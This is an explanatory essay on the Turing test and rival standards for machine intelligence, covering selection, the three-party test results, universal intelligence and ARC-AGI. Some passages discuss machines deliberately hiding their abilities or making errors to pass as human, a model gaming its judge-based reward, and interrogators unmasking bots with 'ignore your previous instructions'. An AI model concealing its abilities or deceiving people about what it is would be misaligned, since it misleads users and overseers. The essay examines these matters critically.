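# Human imitation and its alternatives as goals for machine intelligence

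## Imitation and selection in Turing's 1950 paper

Anyone building an intelligent machine needs a way to tell whether the work has succeeded. One long-standing view, the imitation standard, is that a machine succeeds to the extent that nobody can tell its behaviour from a person's. Rival views judge a machine by how rationally it acts, how much it helps people, or the results of its actions. Another view judges machines by whether they last, meaning whether people keep running and copying them or switch them off.

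The British mathematician Alan Turing published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950. The paper opens with a game, now known as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. It closes with a procedure for producing better machines by trial and rejection, which Turing compared to evolution.

### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to argue about, since answering it from the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. He replaced it with a game played by a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and sends them typed questions, ideally by teleprinter. The interrogator must then say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to cause a wrong answer, while B tries to help the interrogator.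 Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took A's part.

Under the rules, the machine has to do as well as a man who pretends to be a woman; it need not fool everybody. (Later in the article a man takes B's part, so the contest is between a machine and a man.) The well-known figure of 70 per cent is a forecast, not part of the rules. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

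Answers are typed so that the interrogator cannot judge by looks or voice, and the interrogator may not demand practical demonstrations. Questions can cover almost any subject, and Turing gave examples from poetry, chess and arithmetic. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, his imaginary witness pauses for half a minute and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. Turing did not comment on the error there, but he later explained that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The machine therefore has to imitate human weaknesses as well as human abilities. Turing also granted that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a man's and lose the game for that reason. This is one of several objections that now have their own literature.

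### The child machine

Turing thought that a program of about a billion digits would be enough to play the imitation game. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people might finish the program in fifty years if they discarded none of their work, so he wanted a faster method.

Turing attributed the state of an adult mind to its condition at birth, its education, and its other experience. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that the child's brain resembled a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be short. Part of the education would use reward and punishment. The machine would be built so that a punishment signal made the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal made them more likely. Turing recognized that the number of rewards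 and punishments limits how much a pupil can learn from them alone. A child who had to discover a long poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would suffer a great many blows. The teacher would therefore also need a language in which to give orders.

Turing argued that nobody could expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. Turing likened this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

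He gave two reasons for hoping that this would go faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way of measuring advantages, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because once he has traced the cause of a weakness, he can probably think of a change that will cure it. Turing had little evidence for this hope. He had built one child machine and taught it a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count the experiment a success. He had already made the comparison with evolution in a 1948 report, which describes an "evolutionary search" among combinations of genes, with survival value as the criterion. The report is excerpted in the bibliography of genetic programming (the breeding of programs by algorithm) that Langdon maintains.

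*Formal Raising* (2026), a paper on building ethical properties into AI as it develops, treats Turing's child machine as an early statement of the idea that intelligence comes from a structured course of development. It also highlights his remark that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil. This developmental account seems right for the machine's education, but it doesn't cover the process of comparing child machines and discarding some of them, because a rejected machine does not develop and the next attempt starts from another one.

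### What selection requires

Breeders of dogs, pigeons and cattle choose which animals will reproduce. In Darwin's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains it, nature does similar work with no one choosing: food runs short, predators and disease take their share, and only some animals breed. What do the two cases have in common? The summary that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. It has three conditions:

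1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential propagation: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

Lewontin stressed how little these conditions require. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. They also don't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster. Molecules can meet the conditions too. He described experiments on RNA copying itself in a test tube, where a mutant appeared that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary type every 4.1. If both started in equal numbers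 and grew unchecked at those rates, there would be about 1,450 mutants for each ordinary molecule after 41 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute and neither gained on the other.

A variant's fitness is the rate at which it survives or gets copied, whatever the reason. In everyday use, the word suggests health or merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of fitness quotes Herbert Spencer's 1864 formula that the fittest of competing organisms survive, which does not correct this impression. Lewontin's mutant copied itself faster than its rival in one particular mixture, but it was no better in any general sense.

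Lewontin later called his three conditions both necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection, in a wording that the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces. That is too strong, and two of the counterexamples that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects are useful for thinking about machines. In the first, two variants leave equally many offspring, but one does so in half the time. The faster one takes over even though the offspring counts are equal, which is a good reason to define fitness as a rate. In the second, each of two types spreads whenever it is the rarer, so the population settles at a balance and stops changing while selection continues to act on it. One variant may also outbreed another by luck, which biologists call drift. Selection for a trait means that the trait caused the difference in reproduction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia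 of Philosophy notes that unequal reproduction alone does not show this.

Applied to machines, a lineage is a system together with the copies and successors that inherit its traits. A chatbot trained from scratch may not belong to an older chatbot's lineage, even if the company gives it the same product name. In artificial selection, people decide which variants survive or get copied, either case by case or by setting a rule in advance. In natural selection, the environment determines which do, and nobody chooses the outcome. By these definitions, Turing's experimenter practises artificial selection, even though one side of his equation is "natural selection". His two reasons for expecting the process to be fast depend on this, since both rely on the experimenter's intelligence.

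### Test, training method and selecting process

The word "goal" can mean three easily confused things. It can mean a test of success, such as the imitation game, which scores a machine without changing it. It can mean the aim of a training method, such as Turing's course of rewards and punishments, which changes the machine. It can also mean whatever a selection process favours, as when the experimenter keeps one child machine and abandons another. Selection changes the population by determining which machines have successors, but it need not change any individual machine.

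A single criterion can serve in all three roles. Turing planned to prepare his machine for the imitation game by teaching it, and researchers have since used the game itself to generate the training reward. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write what a particular person would have written next in a conversation. A second model, acting as judge, saw that person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one generated. It scored which reply was more likely to be the person's own on a scale from 1 to 7, with 7 favouring the generated reply. The reward was (min{s, 5} − 1)/6, where s is the score, so scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earned the same reward. The researchers set this cap because, in preliminary runs, the model had learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. Human judges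 later compared the finished model's replies with real ones. They picked the model's reply 57 per cent of the time in chats with an AI assistant and 50 per cent of the time in Reddit discussions, where 50 per cent is chance.

The need for a ceiling shows what can happen when a test becomes a training method. A score of 7 on a test is just a surprising result, but when the score is used as a reward, training pushes the model toward a 7, which can make it less like the person it should resemble.

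The target of imitation also does not have to be a person. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) rewarded a small model whenever a stronger model mistook the small model's answers for its own. The training did not use the correct answers, yet accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 55.7 to 68.8 per cent, and accuracy in the other three subjects rose as well. In a single run with a different model as judge, the share of the small model's mathematics answers that fooled the judge rose from 85 to 88 per cent, while measured accuracy fell to 33.1 per cent. The small model had drifted into a notation that the marking program did not accept, so the fall does not necessarily mean that it got worse at mathematics. Even so, the result shows that imitation and task performance need to be measured separately.

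### Selecting chatbots that pass for people

Imitation is a possible goal for machine intelligence, and selection is a process that can serve it, although the two are sometimes presented as rival goals. No one can say what selection will produce until its criterion is specified, and that criterion can be how well a machine imitates humans.

In a hypothetical example, an owner has 200 chatbots, half casual and half encyclopaedic. The casual ones make typing slips, lose interest, and admit to knowing nothing about opera. The encyclopaedic ones answer every question fully and correctly. Each chatbot plays one round of the imitation game against a person, and the owner keeps only those that the interrogator picks as the human. If interrogators pick a casual chatbot 40 per cent of the time and an encyclopaedic one 20 per cent of the time, then on average 40 casual and 20 encyclopaedic chatbots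 survive. The owner copies the survivors in proportion until there are 200 again, about 133 of them casual, and holds another round.

If p is the casual share before a round, the share afterwards is

p′ = 0.4p / (0.4p + 0.2(1 − p)).

The odds in favour of the casual kind double each round. After seven rounds they are 128 to 1, and one or two encyclopaedic chatbots remain. No chatbot has learned anything, but the population now passes for human just under 40 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent at the start.

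The change depends on all three of Lewontin's conditions. If the chatbots were all alike, the owner would have nothing to choose between. If the owner chose which ones to keep at random, any change in the shares would be drift. If each copy took its manner at random from the original mixture, the casual share would return to a half after every round. Copying alone also cannot raise the population's pass rate above 40 per cent. Some copies must differ from their parents, so that a chatbot that passes half the time can appear and spread.

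Li, Gauci and Groß (2016), in *Turing learning*, ran a process of this kind with robots in the place of people. One population of programs imitated the movements of robots in a swarm, while a second population of programs, the classifiers, tried to tell the imitations from the real thing. A program's score was the share of classifiers that it misled:

r(j) = (1/N) Σ m(i, j),

where N is the number of classifiers and m(i, j) is 1 if classifier i took program j's movements for genuine and 0 if it did not. The classifiers earned their own scores for judging correctly, and both populations evolved together. The method recovered the rules that the robots followed, in simulation and with physical robots. Because the judges improved as well, a trick that fooled one generation of them might fail with the next, a safeguard that the chatbot owner's fixed panel lacks. Li and colleagues point out that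 generative adversarial networks, an independent invention of 2014, rest on essentially the same idea but adjust a single generator by gradient descent, which makes imitation the aim of a training method.

If the owner of the chatbots instead keeps those that answer the most sums correctly, and copies them as before, the encyclopaedic kind takes over. Any interrogator who asks for a long addition will then be able to tell that it is a machine. If the owner leaves and the programs copy themselves wherever a computer has room, selection favours whatever helps a program get copied there, including resemblance to a person only if that helps.

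## Being indistinguishable from a person as a test of intelligence

A developer can select chatbots for passing as human or for doing arithmetic correctly. People who prefer the first criterion usually hold that passing as human is evidence of thought, and their argument starts from how we judge whether other people think.

### The argument from other people

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

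1. We credit other people with thought on the strength of what they say and do, since nobody can look into anyone else's mind.
2. A typed conversation can draw out most of the behaviour that matters for this purpose.
3. The same evidence should count for a machine as for a person.
4. Therefore, if nobody can tell a machine's conversation from a person's, we should credit the machine with thought.

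Turing defended the first premise against Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. People avoid arguing endlessly about this, he wrote, by adopting the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Harnad (1991) generalized the point in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, where he argued that in practice we all use some form of Turing test.

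Turing supported the second premise by pointing to the oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has only memorized it. His imaginary examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day". The writer replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the writer says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the writer explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A recording could supply the sonnet, but it could hardly supply the answers to such questions.

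The third premise is the easiest to doubt. When we take a stranger to be thinking, we rely on her having a body, a childhood and a brain much like our own, as well as on her conversation. A machine might match only the conversation. People did credit one another with thought even before they knew what brains did, but they knew they were dealing with other humans, so ordinary life gives us little practice in judging by talk alone.

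### A test for seagulls

Turing considered the objection that a machine might lose the imitation game only because it thinks in its own way. He called the objection very strong, but said it need not trouble us if someone builds a machine that plays the game well anyway. His reply lets us infer thought from a pass without inferring anything from a failure. It is a poor defence of the game as a goal, though, because a builder who keeps only the machines that pass will discard any that think well but talk strangely.

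In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) illustrates this difficulty with a fable about a Nordic island whose only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight but fail, because a pebble can move through the air and a cloud can stay up in it without flying. They settle on a Seagull Test, which a machine passes if they can't tell it from a real seagull on radar, however long they watch. Bullets and soap bubbles correctly fail the test, but so do jets, helicopters, bats and hummingbirds.

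French accepted that any machine that passed Turing's test would be intelligent, but he thought only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass. He proposed that the interrogator expose any other machine by asking "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people form without noticing. For example, people recognize "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". The day before the test, the interrogator would time how quickly a sample of people recognized such words. She would then time both candidates and conclude that the one whose results were closer to the sample's average was the human.

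If reaction times seem an unfair measure of intelligence, the interrogator could instead ask for ratings from 0 to 10 of "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, or dry leaves as a hiding place. French expected people to find the cereal's name awful and the bear's rather cute, because "Flugly" reminds them of "cuddly" as well as "ugly". No programmer could list the associations of every word that somebody might invent. French also saw no way to ban such questions, since a test of intelligence should include questions about analogies and categories, which depend on the same associations.

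Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body could answer subcognitive questions appropriately by using statistical information. The reply is good in principle, because people leave traces of their associations in what they write, and a machine can learn these without having had experiences such as hiding in a pile of leaves. Large language models, which learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of human writing, have since made the reply more plausible.

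Even if Turney is right, the fable's argument still holds, because it assumes only that some intelligent things would fail the test. French thought that an intelligent machine would need some network of associations beneath its reasoning, but saw no reason for it to match ours. French (2000) still held that any machine that passed the standard test would be intelligent, but that the test was too anthropocentric to be a reasonable test of machine intelligence in general.

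### Aircraft and birds

Would-be aviators actually made the same mistake, as *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) recalls. For centuries they copied birds, building flapping wings and sometimes adding a beak, which was sensible enough when nobody knew what kept a bird up. Progress came once engineers split flight into separate problems, such as lift, power-to-weight ratio and control of pitch and yaw, and solved each by whatever means worked. The resulting aircraft can fly at three times the speed of sound, although they cannot land on a branch as a bird can. Engineers found the aerofoil by experimenting with artificial wings, and people recognized one in a gull's wing only afterwards.

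Hayes and Ford concluded that AI should stop trying to imitate people. They observed that there is no shortage of human beings, and that the most useful programs are often useful because they are unlike us. Whitby used the same comparison in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (1997), and complained that researchers who imitate people build intellectual statues when they need intellectual tools.

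The analogy is weaker than it looks, because we can define flight without mentioning birds, at least well enough to know when an aeroplane has flown, but nobody has an equally uncontroversial account of intelligence. That is why the islanders resorted to radar and why a game appealed to Turing. Whitby conceded that no such account existed. He wanted one that referred to neither humans nor machines, as aerodynamics refers to neither birds nor aircraft, and he complained that the test gave researchers an excuse not to look for it. Until someone finds one, copying the one clear example is no less reasonable than it was for the early aviators. The alternative is a standard that doesn't depend on defining intelligence, such as how well a machine makes decisions or how much it helps people.

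The imitation game cannot have wasted much of AI researchers' time, because few of them pursued it as a goal. Whitby claimed that it inspired AI until 1966, distracted researchers from more promising work until 1973, and after that distracted mainly philosophers, but his evidence is thin. He admitted that few researchers would agree, if asked outright, that work on the imitation game was useful AI research, and he placed its influence at a "subconscious or subcultural" level. Hayes and Ford had firmer evidence, a 1993 textbook that defined AI as the enterprise of building a system that can reliably pass the test. Yet they also thought that by 1995 anyone who announced the test as an immediate research goal would probably not be taken seriously.

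Some programmers directly pursued the goal of making a program indistinguishable from a person, in a competition for the Loebner Prize. Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, judged that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

Whitby also predicted that machines would probably never pass the Turing test, because a machine built to pass it would have little use and he doubted that larger and faster computers would be enough. Language models eventually did pass, but he was partly right about how it would happen, since they were general-purpose products rather than machines built for the test. Their makers trained them on human writing, however, and this kind of copying proved far more productive than copying birds had been for building aircraft.

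### Mistakes on purpose

A machine that gets sums wrong on purpose, as Turing proposed, has to choose its errors carefully. The answer in his sample sum has one wrong digit, the kind of mistake people make, whereas an answer of 12 would arouse suspicion. Turing remarked that a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake.

A machine's score therefore need not rise with its ability. Better arithmetic improves its chances of passing until it adds about as well as a person. Beyond that point, its chances fall unless it hides the extra ability, and the interrogator cannot tell a machine that is unable to add from one that is pretending to be. The same is true of speed, knowledge and spelling. Hayes and Ford describe a Loebner winner that sometimes mistyped a word, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. In the same competition, some judges took a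 woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs of information.

Hayes and Ford concluded that the game calls for an "artificial con artist". A defender of the game can reply that a good con artist has to be clever, since he must anticipate what other people will expect. That seems right when the machine works out its own disguise, but when someone else supplies it, some of the credit belongs to that person. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that once people base decisions on a measure, they have a reason to find ways of scoring well without the quality it was supposed to track. It therefore predicts that the first machine to pass will be neither conscious nor intelligent.

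### The three-party experiment

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) is the peer-reviewed version of an experiment that Jones and Bergen first released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and, as a replication, 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. After exclusions, they analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

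The language models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Jones and Bergen gave each model a basic prompt containing an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, the participants' instructions, and some recent news. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They also delayed each machine's messages based on message length. For comparison they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

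The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

| System | Both groups | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa, persona | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| LLaMa, no persona | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| ELIZA | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21 | 17 | 25 |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators did no better than chance against it, and both models passed when given the persona. Turing's forecast of at most 70 per cent correct identifications was less demanding, and GPT-4.5 met it even without the persona, since interrogators were right in 64 per cent of its games. His original criterion is harder to apply because it compares the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, whereas the human witnesses in this experiment only had to be themselves.

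Hayes and Ford had objected to the whole design on statistical grounds, because an experiment that succeeds by detecting no difference cannot settle whether there is none or whether the judges looked in the wrong places. Jones and Bergen had two safeguards. ELIZA's results fell clearly below chance in both groups, which showed that the interrogators could detect a weak imitation. The researchers also tested whether any machine won significantly more than half its games, a difference an experiment can detect. With the persona, GPT-4.5 did so in both groups and LLaMa did so only on Prolific.

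The objection holds for the weaker results. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 42 per cent of its 76 games on Prolific. That was not significantly worse than the 50 per cent expected from a perfect imitation of a person, nor significantly better than the result for ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program. The 73 per cent result is much more secure, but it is an odd sort of success, because a machine that wins more than half its games must match the interrogators' idea of a person better than people do.

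The interrogators seldom conducted anything like Turing's oral examination. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, which counts against French's prediction, although nobody first polled a sample of people and compared averages, as he proposed. Verdicts that cited a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate. One interrogator noticed that a witness did not know something any AI should know, so feigning ignorance can still help a machine pass as human.

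### Longer games and better judges

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a further study with 205 people on Prolific, in which every game lasted fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that interrogators picked GPT-5 with the persona as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa with the persona in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. Even with the extra ten minutes, the judges could not reliably tell GPT-5 or LLaMa from a person, though they were the same sort of judges as before.

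Whether the same machine-written conversation can be distinguished from a person's depends on who is judging. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, identified the human in 89 per cent of pairs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 78 per cent, against 55 per cent for human judges. The persona cut human accuracy from 69 to 40 per cent and Opus's from 96 to 59, while GPTZero's stayed about the same. But GPTZero was right in only 59 per cent of the pairs involving ELIZA, whereas Opus was right in all of them. The language models' advantage as judges may not last, because the best of them came out after the models they were judging and may have been trained on similar text.

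Judges who know the person being imitated have another advantage. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a machine could pass for one of the study's authors, using ten years of that person's messages. The interrogators were the author's friends and colleagues. When the machine and a friend both pretended to be the author, interrogators chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. When the machine faced the real author, they chose the author in 13 of 20. This design includes the human impersonator that Jones and Bergen's lacked, but neither result differs significantly from chance. In the second case, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 43 and 82 per cent, so Wellyanto and colleagues rightly base their argument on the method rather than on these results.

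### How much a pass is worth

Passing the test shows that a machine can stand in for a stranger in a short typed chat without the other party noticing. This matters for fraud and online trust, whatever it implies about thought. *RogueAI* (2026), a paper on detecting deceptive AI in dialogue, observes that few researchers now regard a pass as robust evidence of intelligence. It attributes this to fluent, appropriate text no longer being the scarce sign of thought it once was.

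The strength of evidence for a hypothesis depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that a thinking machine would pass the test 70 per cent of the time and an unthinking one 1 per cent. A pass then multiplies the odds that a machine thinks by 70. If unthinking machines would pass 35 per cent of the time, a pass only doubles the odds. But we can't find out how often unthinking machines pass without already knowing which machines think. Someone who believes that language models think has no reason to accept the higher figure, so the dispute returns to whether machines can think, the question Turing wanted to replace.

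The persona is a stronger reason to doubt that the test measures intelligence. The same model, GPT-4.5, won 36 per cent of its games without the persona and 73 per cent with it. If the win rate measured intelligence, a description of a shy young person who uses slang would have doubled the model's intelligence. One could reply that the prompt only brought out an ability the model already had. Bergen grants this in Dolan's report, where he suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so, which the researchers had done for them in this experiment.

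## Rational performance and help to people as rival standards

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether they measure a machine against people or against an ideal of rationality. The Turing test belongs under "acting humanly". Russell and Norvig preferred "acting rationally", which means choosing the action expected to score best on some performance measure, given what the machine has perceived and already knows.

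A rational choice can turn out badly. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player will say yes again, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the better choice given the evidence.

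The textbook's standard does not specify a performance measure. A chess program and a robot vacuum cleaner can each act rationally by its own measure, but we would still not know which was more intelligent. To compare them, we would need a measure that covers more than one job.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter went through psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one phrase, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the phrase into a formula:

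Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
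- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. The weights can't all be equal, because E is infinite and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because they wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

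A toy version with two environments shows how the sum works. The agent has two buttons, up and down, and a correct press in round k earns 2^(−k), so a perfect run earns 1 in total. In the constant environment, up is always correct. In the alternating environment, any first press is correct, and each later press is correct if it differs from the one before. Suppose the shortest descriptions of these environments take 2 and 4 bits, which gives weights of 1/4 and 1/16.

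One agent always presses up. Another alternates, starting with up. A third, the learner, presses up twice, then keeps pressing up if the second press earned a reward, or alternates if it didn't. In the alternating environment, the learner misses only the second round's reward of 1/4, so its total there is 3/4.

| Agent | Reward, constant | Reward, alternating | Υ | Υ with the weights swapped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
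| Always up | 1 | 1/2 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Alternates | 2/3 | 1 | 0.229 | 0.292 |
| Learner | 1 | 3/4 | 0.297 | 0.250 |

With the original weights, the learner scores highest, and no other agent could beat it in this two-environment world. AIXI is Legg and Hutter's name for the agent with the highest possible score over all of E. They also explain that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it excels in one complicated environment, which carries little weight, and is useless in the rest. The chess champion Garry Kasparov, by contrast, would still play well if the rules changed.

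The measure's obvious drawback is that nobody can calculate it exactly. No program can work out K for every environment, so any actual score is an approximation. Legg and Hutter replied that they were offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although no one can check a sequence for every pattern. Legg and Hutter think this is better than defining randomness by a fixed list of checks, which a clever forger could satisfy. For practical purposes, they suggested sampling environments at random and weighting the results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building a usable test and admitted that it was not straightforward.

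The choice of reference machine is a worse problem. A pattern that takes a long program on one computer may take a short one on another. In the last column of the table, the alternating environment has the 2-bit description and the constant one has the 4-bit description, so the agent that merely alternates, which came last before, now beats the learner. Legg and Hutter knew rankings could change this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that it can be arbitrarily large. With a perversely chosen reference machine, AIXI scores close to the minimum, and any computable agent, however stupid, can score close to the maximum.

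*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring a natural reference machine, meaning one that is easy to simulate on some standard machine, but notes that someone must then choose the standard machine. A critic can also reject the weighting altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but sees no justification for appealing to Occam's razor.

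Whitby had asked for an account of intelligence that mentions neither humans nor machines, and this formula is probably the closest anyone has come. It shows that such an account is possible, but it still depends on a point of view, because someone must decide which environments count as simple.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

Legg and Hutter left energy and computing power out of their measure of intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make us think it more intelligent. Lawrence (2017) takes the opposite view in *Living Together*. If two agents have the same goal and the same information, he considers the one that reaches the goal with fewer resources more intelligent.

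The rat seems to me a good answer about energy, but not about experience. Most teachers would consider a pupil who masters algebra in a week brighter than one who takes ten years, even if both end up with the same marks. Universal intelligence captures some of this, since an agent loses reward while it is learning. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence entirely by how efficiently a system learns.

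Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His measure has four ingredients: the scope of tasks, how far each task goes beyond what the system has prepared for (generalization difficulty), the knowledge built into the system at the start (priors), and the practice it gets (experience). A system scores higher if it reaches a given level of skill on harder generalizations, and lower if it needs more priors or experience to do so. Skill alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with hand-written rules or large amounts of training data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we mean by the word.

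To test the idea, Chollet designed a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the puzzles are meant to be easy for people and to resist memorization and brute force. Systems beat the first version by using enormous amounts of computing, so a second version followed. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

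*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, which puts the solver in unfamiliar interactive environments and counts how many moves it needs to solve each one the first time it encounters them. A system beats the benchmark when it needs no more moves than people do, on average, across a private set of environments. The count leaves out the computing a machine does between moves, so a system that uses a great deal of computing can still do well.

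When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 per cent. Developers had already beaten the first version of the puzzles, so a low score at launch does not show that a benchmark will stay hard.

A high score would not be easy to interpret either, because it depends partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages the model's access to earlier moves. A developer can raise the score by improving the harness without changing the model, and people can then disagree about whether to credit the model or the harness.

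Chollet's definition suggests a way to approach such a dispute. If the improvements would help with almost any long task, they are part of a capable system and it seems fair to count them. But improvements that encode what engineers know about this type of game are priors, which should lower the machine's score for intelligence even as they raise its benchmark score. We cannot tell from the benchmark score alone how much of the machine's success came from its own learning.

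*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the broader worry that ARC-AGI may measure only aptitude at one class of puzzle. Unlike universal intelligence, ARC-AGI also depends on human performance to set the pass mark. Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, objects to grading machines on a human scale at all, because a machine's intelligence need not develop in the same direction as ours or be measurable in our terms. This objection applies less to ARC-AGI than to the imitation game, where a machine would reveal itself by solving every puzzle in half the usual number of moves.

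### Imitating workers or extending them

None of these measures takes account of whether a machine is useful to people. Rewards in Legg and Hutter's formula can be for anything, including things nobody wants done. Michael Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at Berkeley, wanted engineers to start with what would be useful to people. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2019), he called the attempt to reproduce human intelligence in machines "human-imitative AI" and contrasted it with intelligence augmentation, in which computing and data extend what people can do. A search engine, for example, extends our memory and our knowledge of facts.

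Jordan argued that success at imitating humans is neither sufficient nor necessary for solving the more useful problems. Self-driving cars illustrate the point that it is not necessary. A system that coordinates thousands of them might look more like air-traffic control than like thousands of imitation human drivers, each guessing what the others will do.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, added an argument about power in *The Turing Trap* (2022). It runs roughly as follows:

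1. A machine that reproduces what workers already do can take their place, while a machine that lets them do new things makes them more valuable.
2. Workers whom a machine can replace lose bargaining power, both economic and political.
3. Having lost it, they cannot rely on redistribution, because whoever controls the machines can later change the terms.
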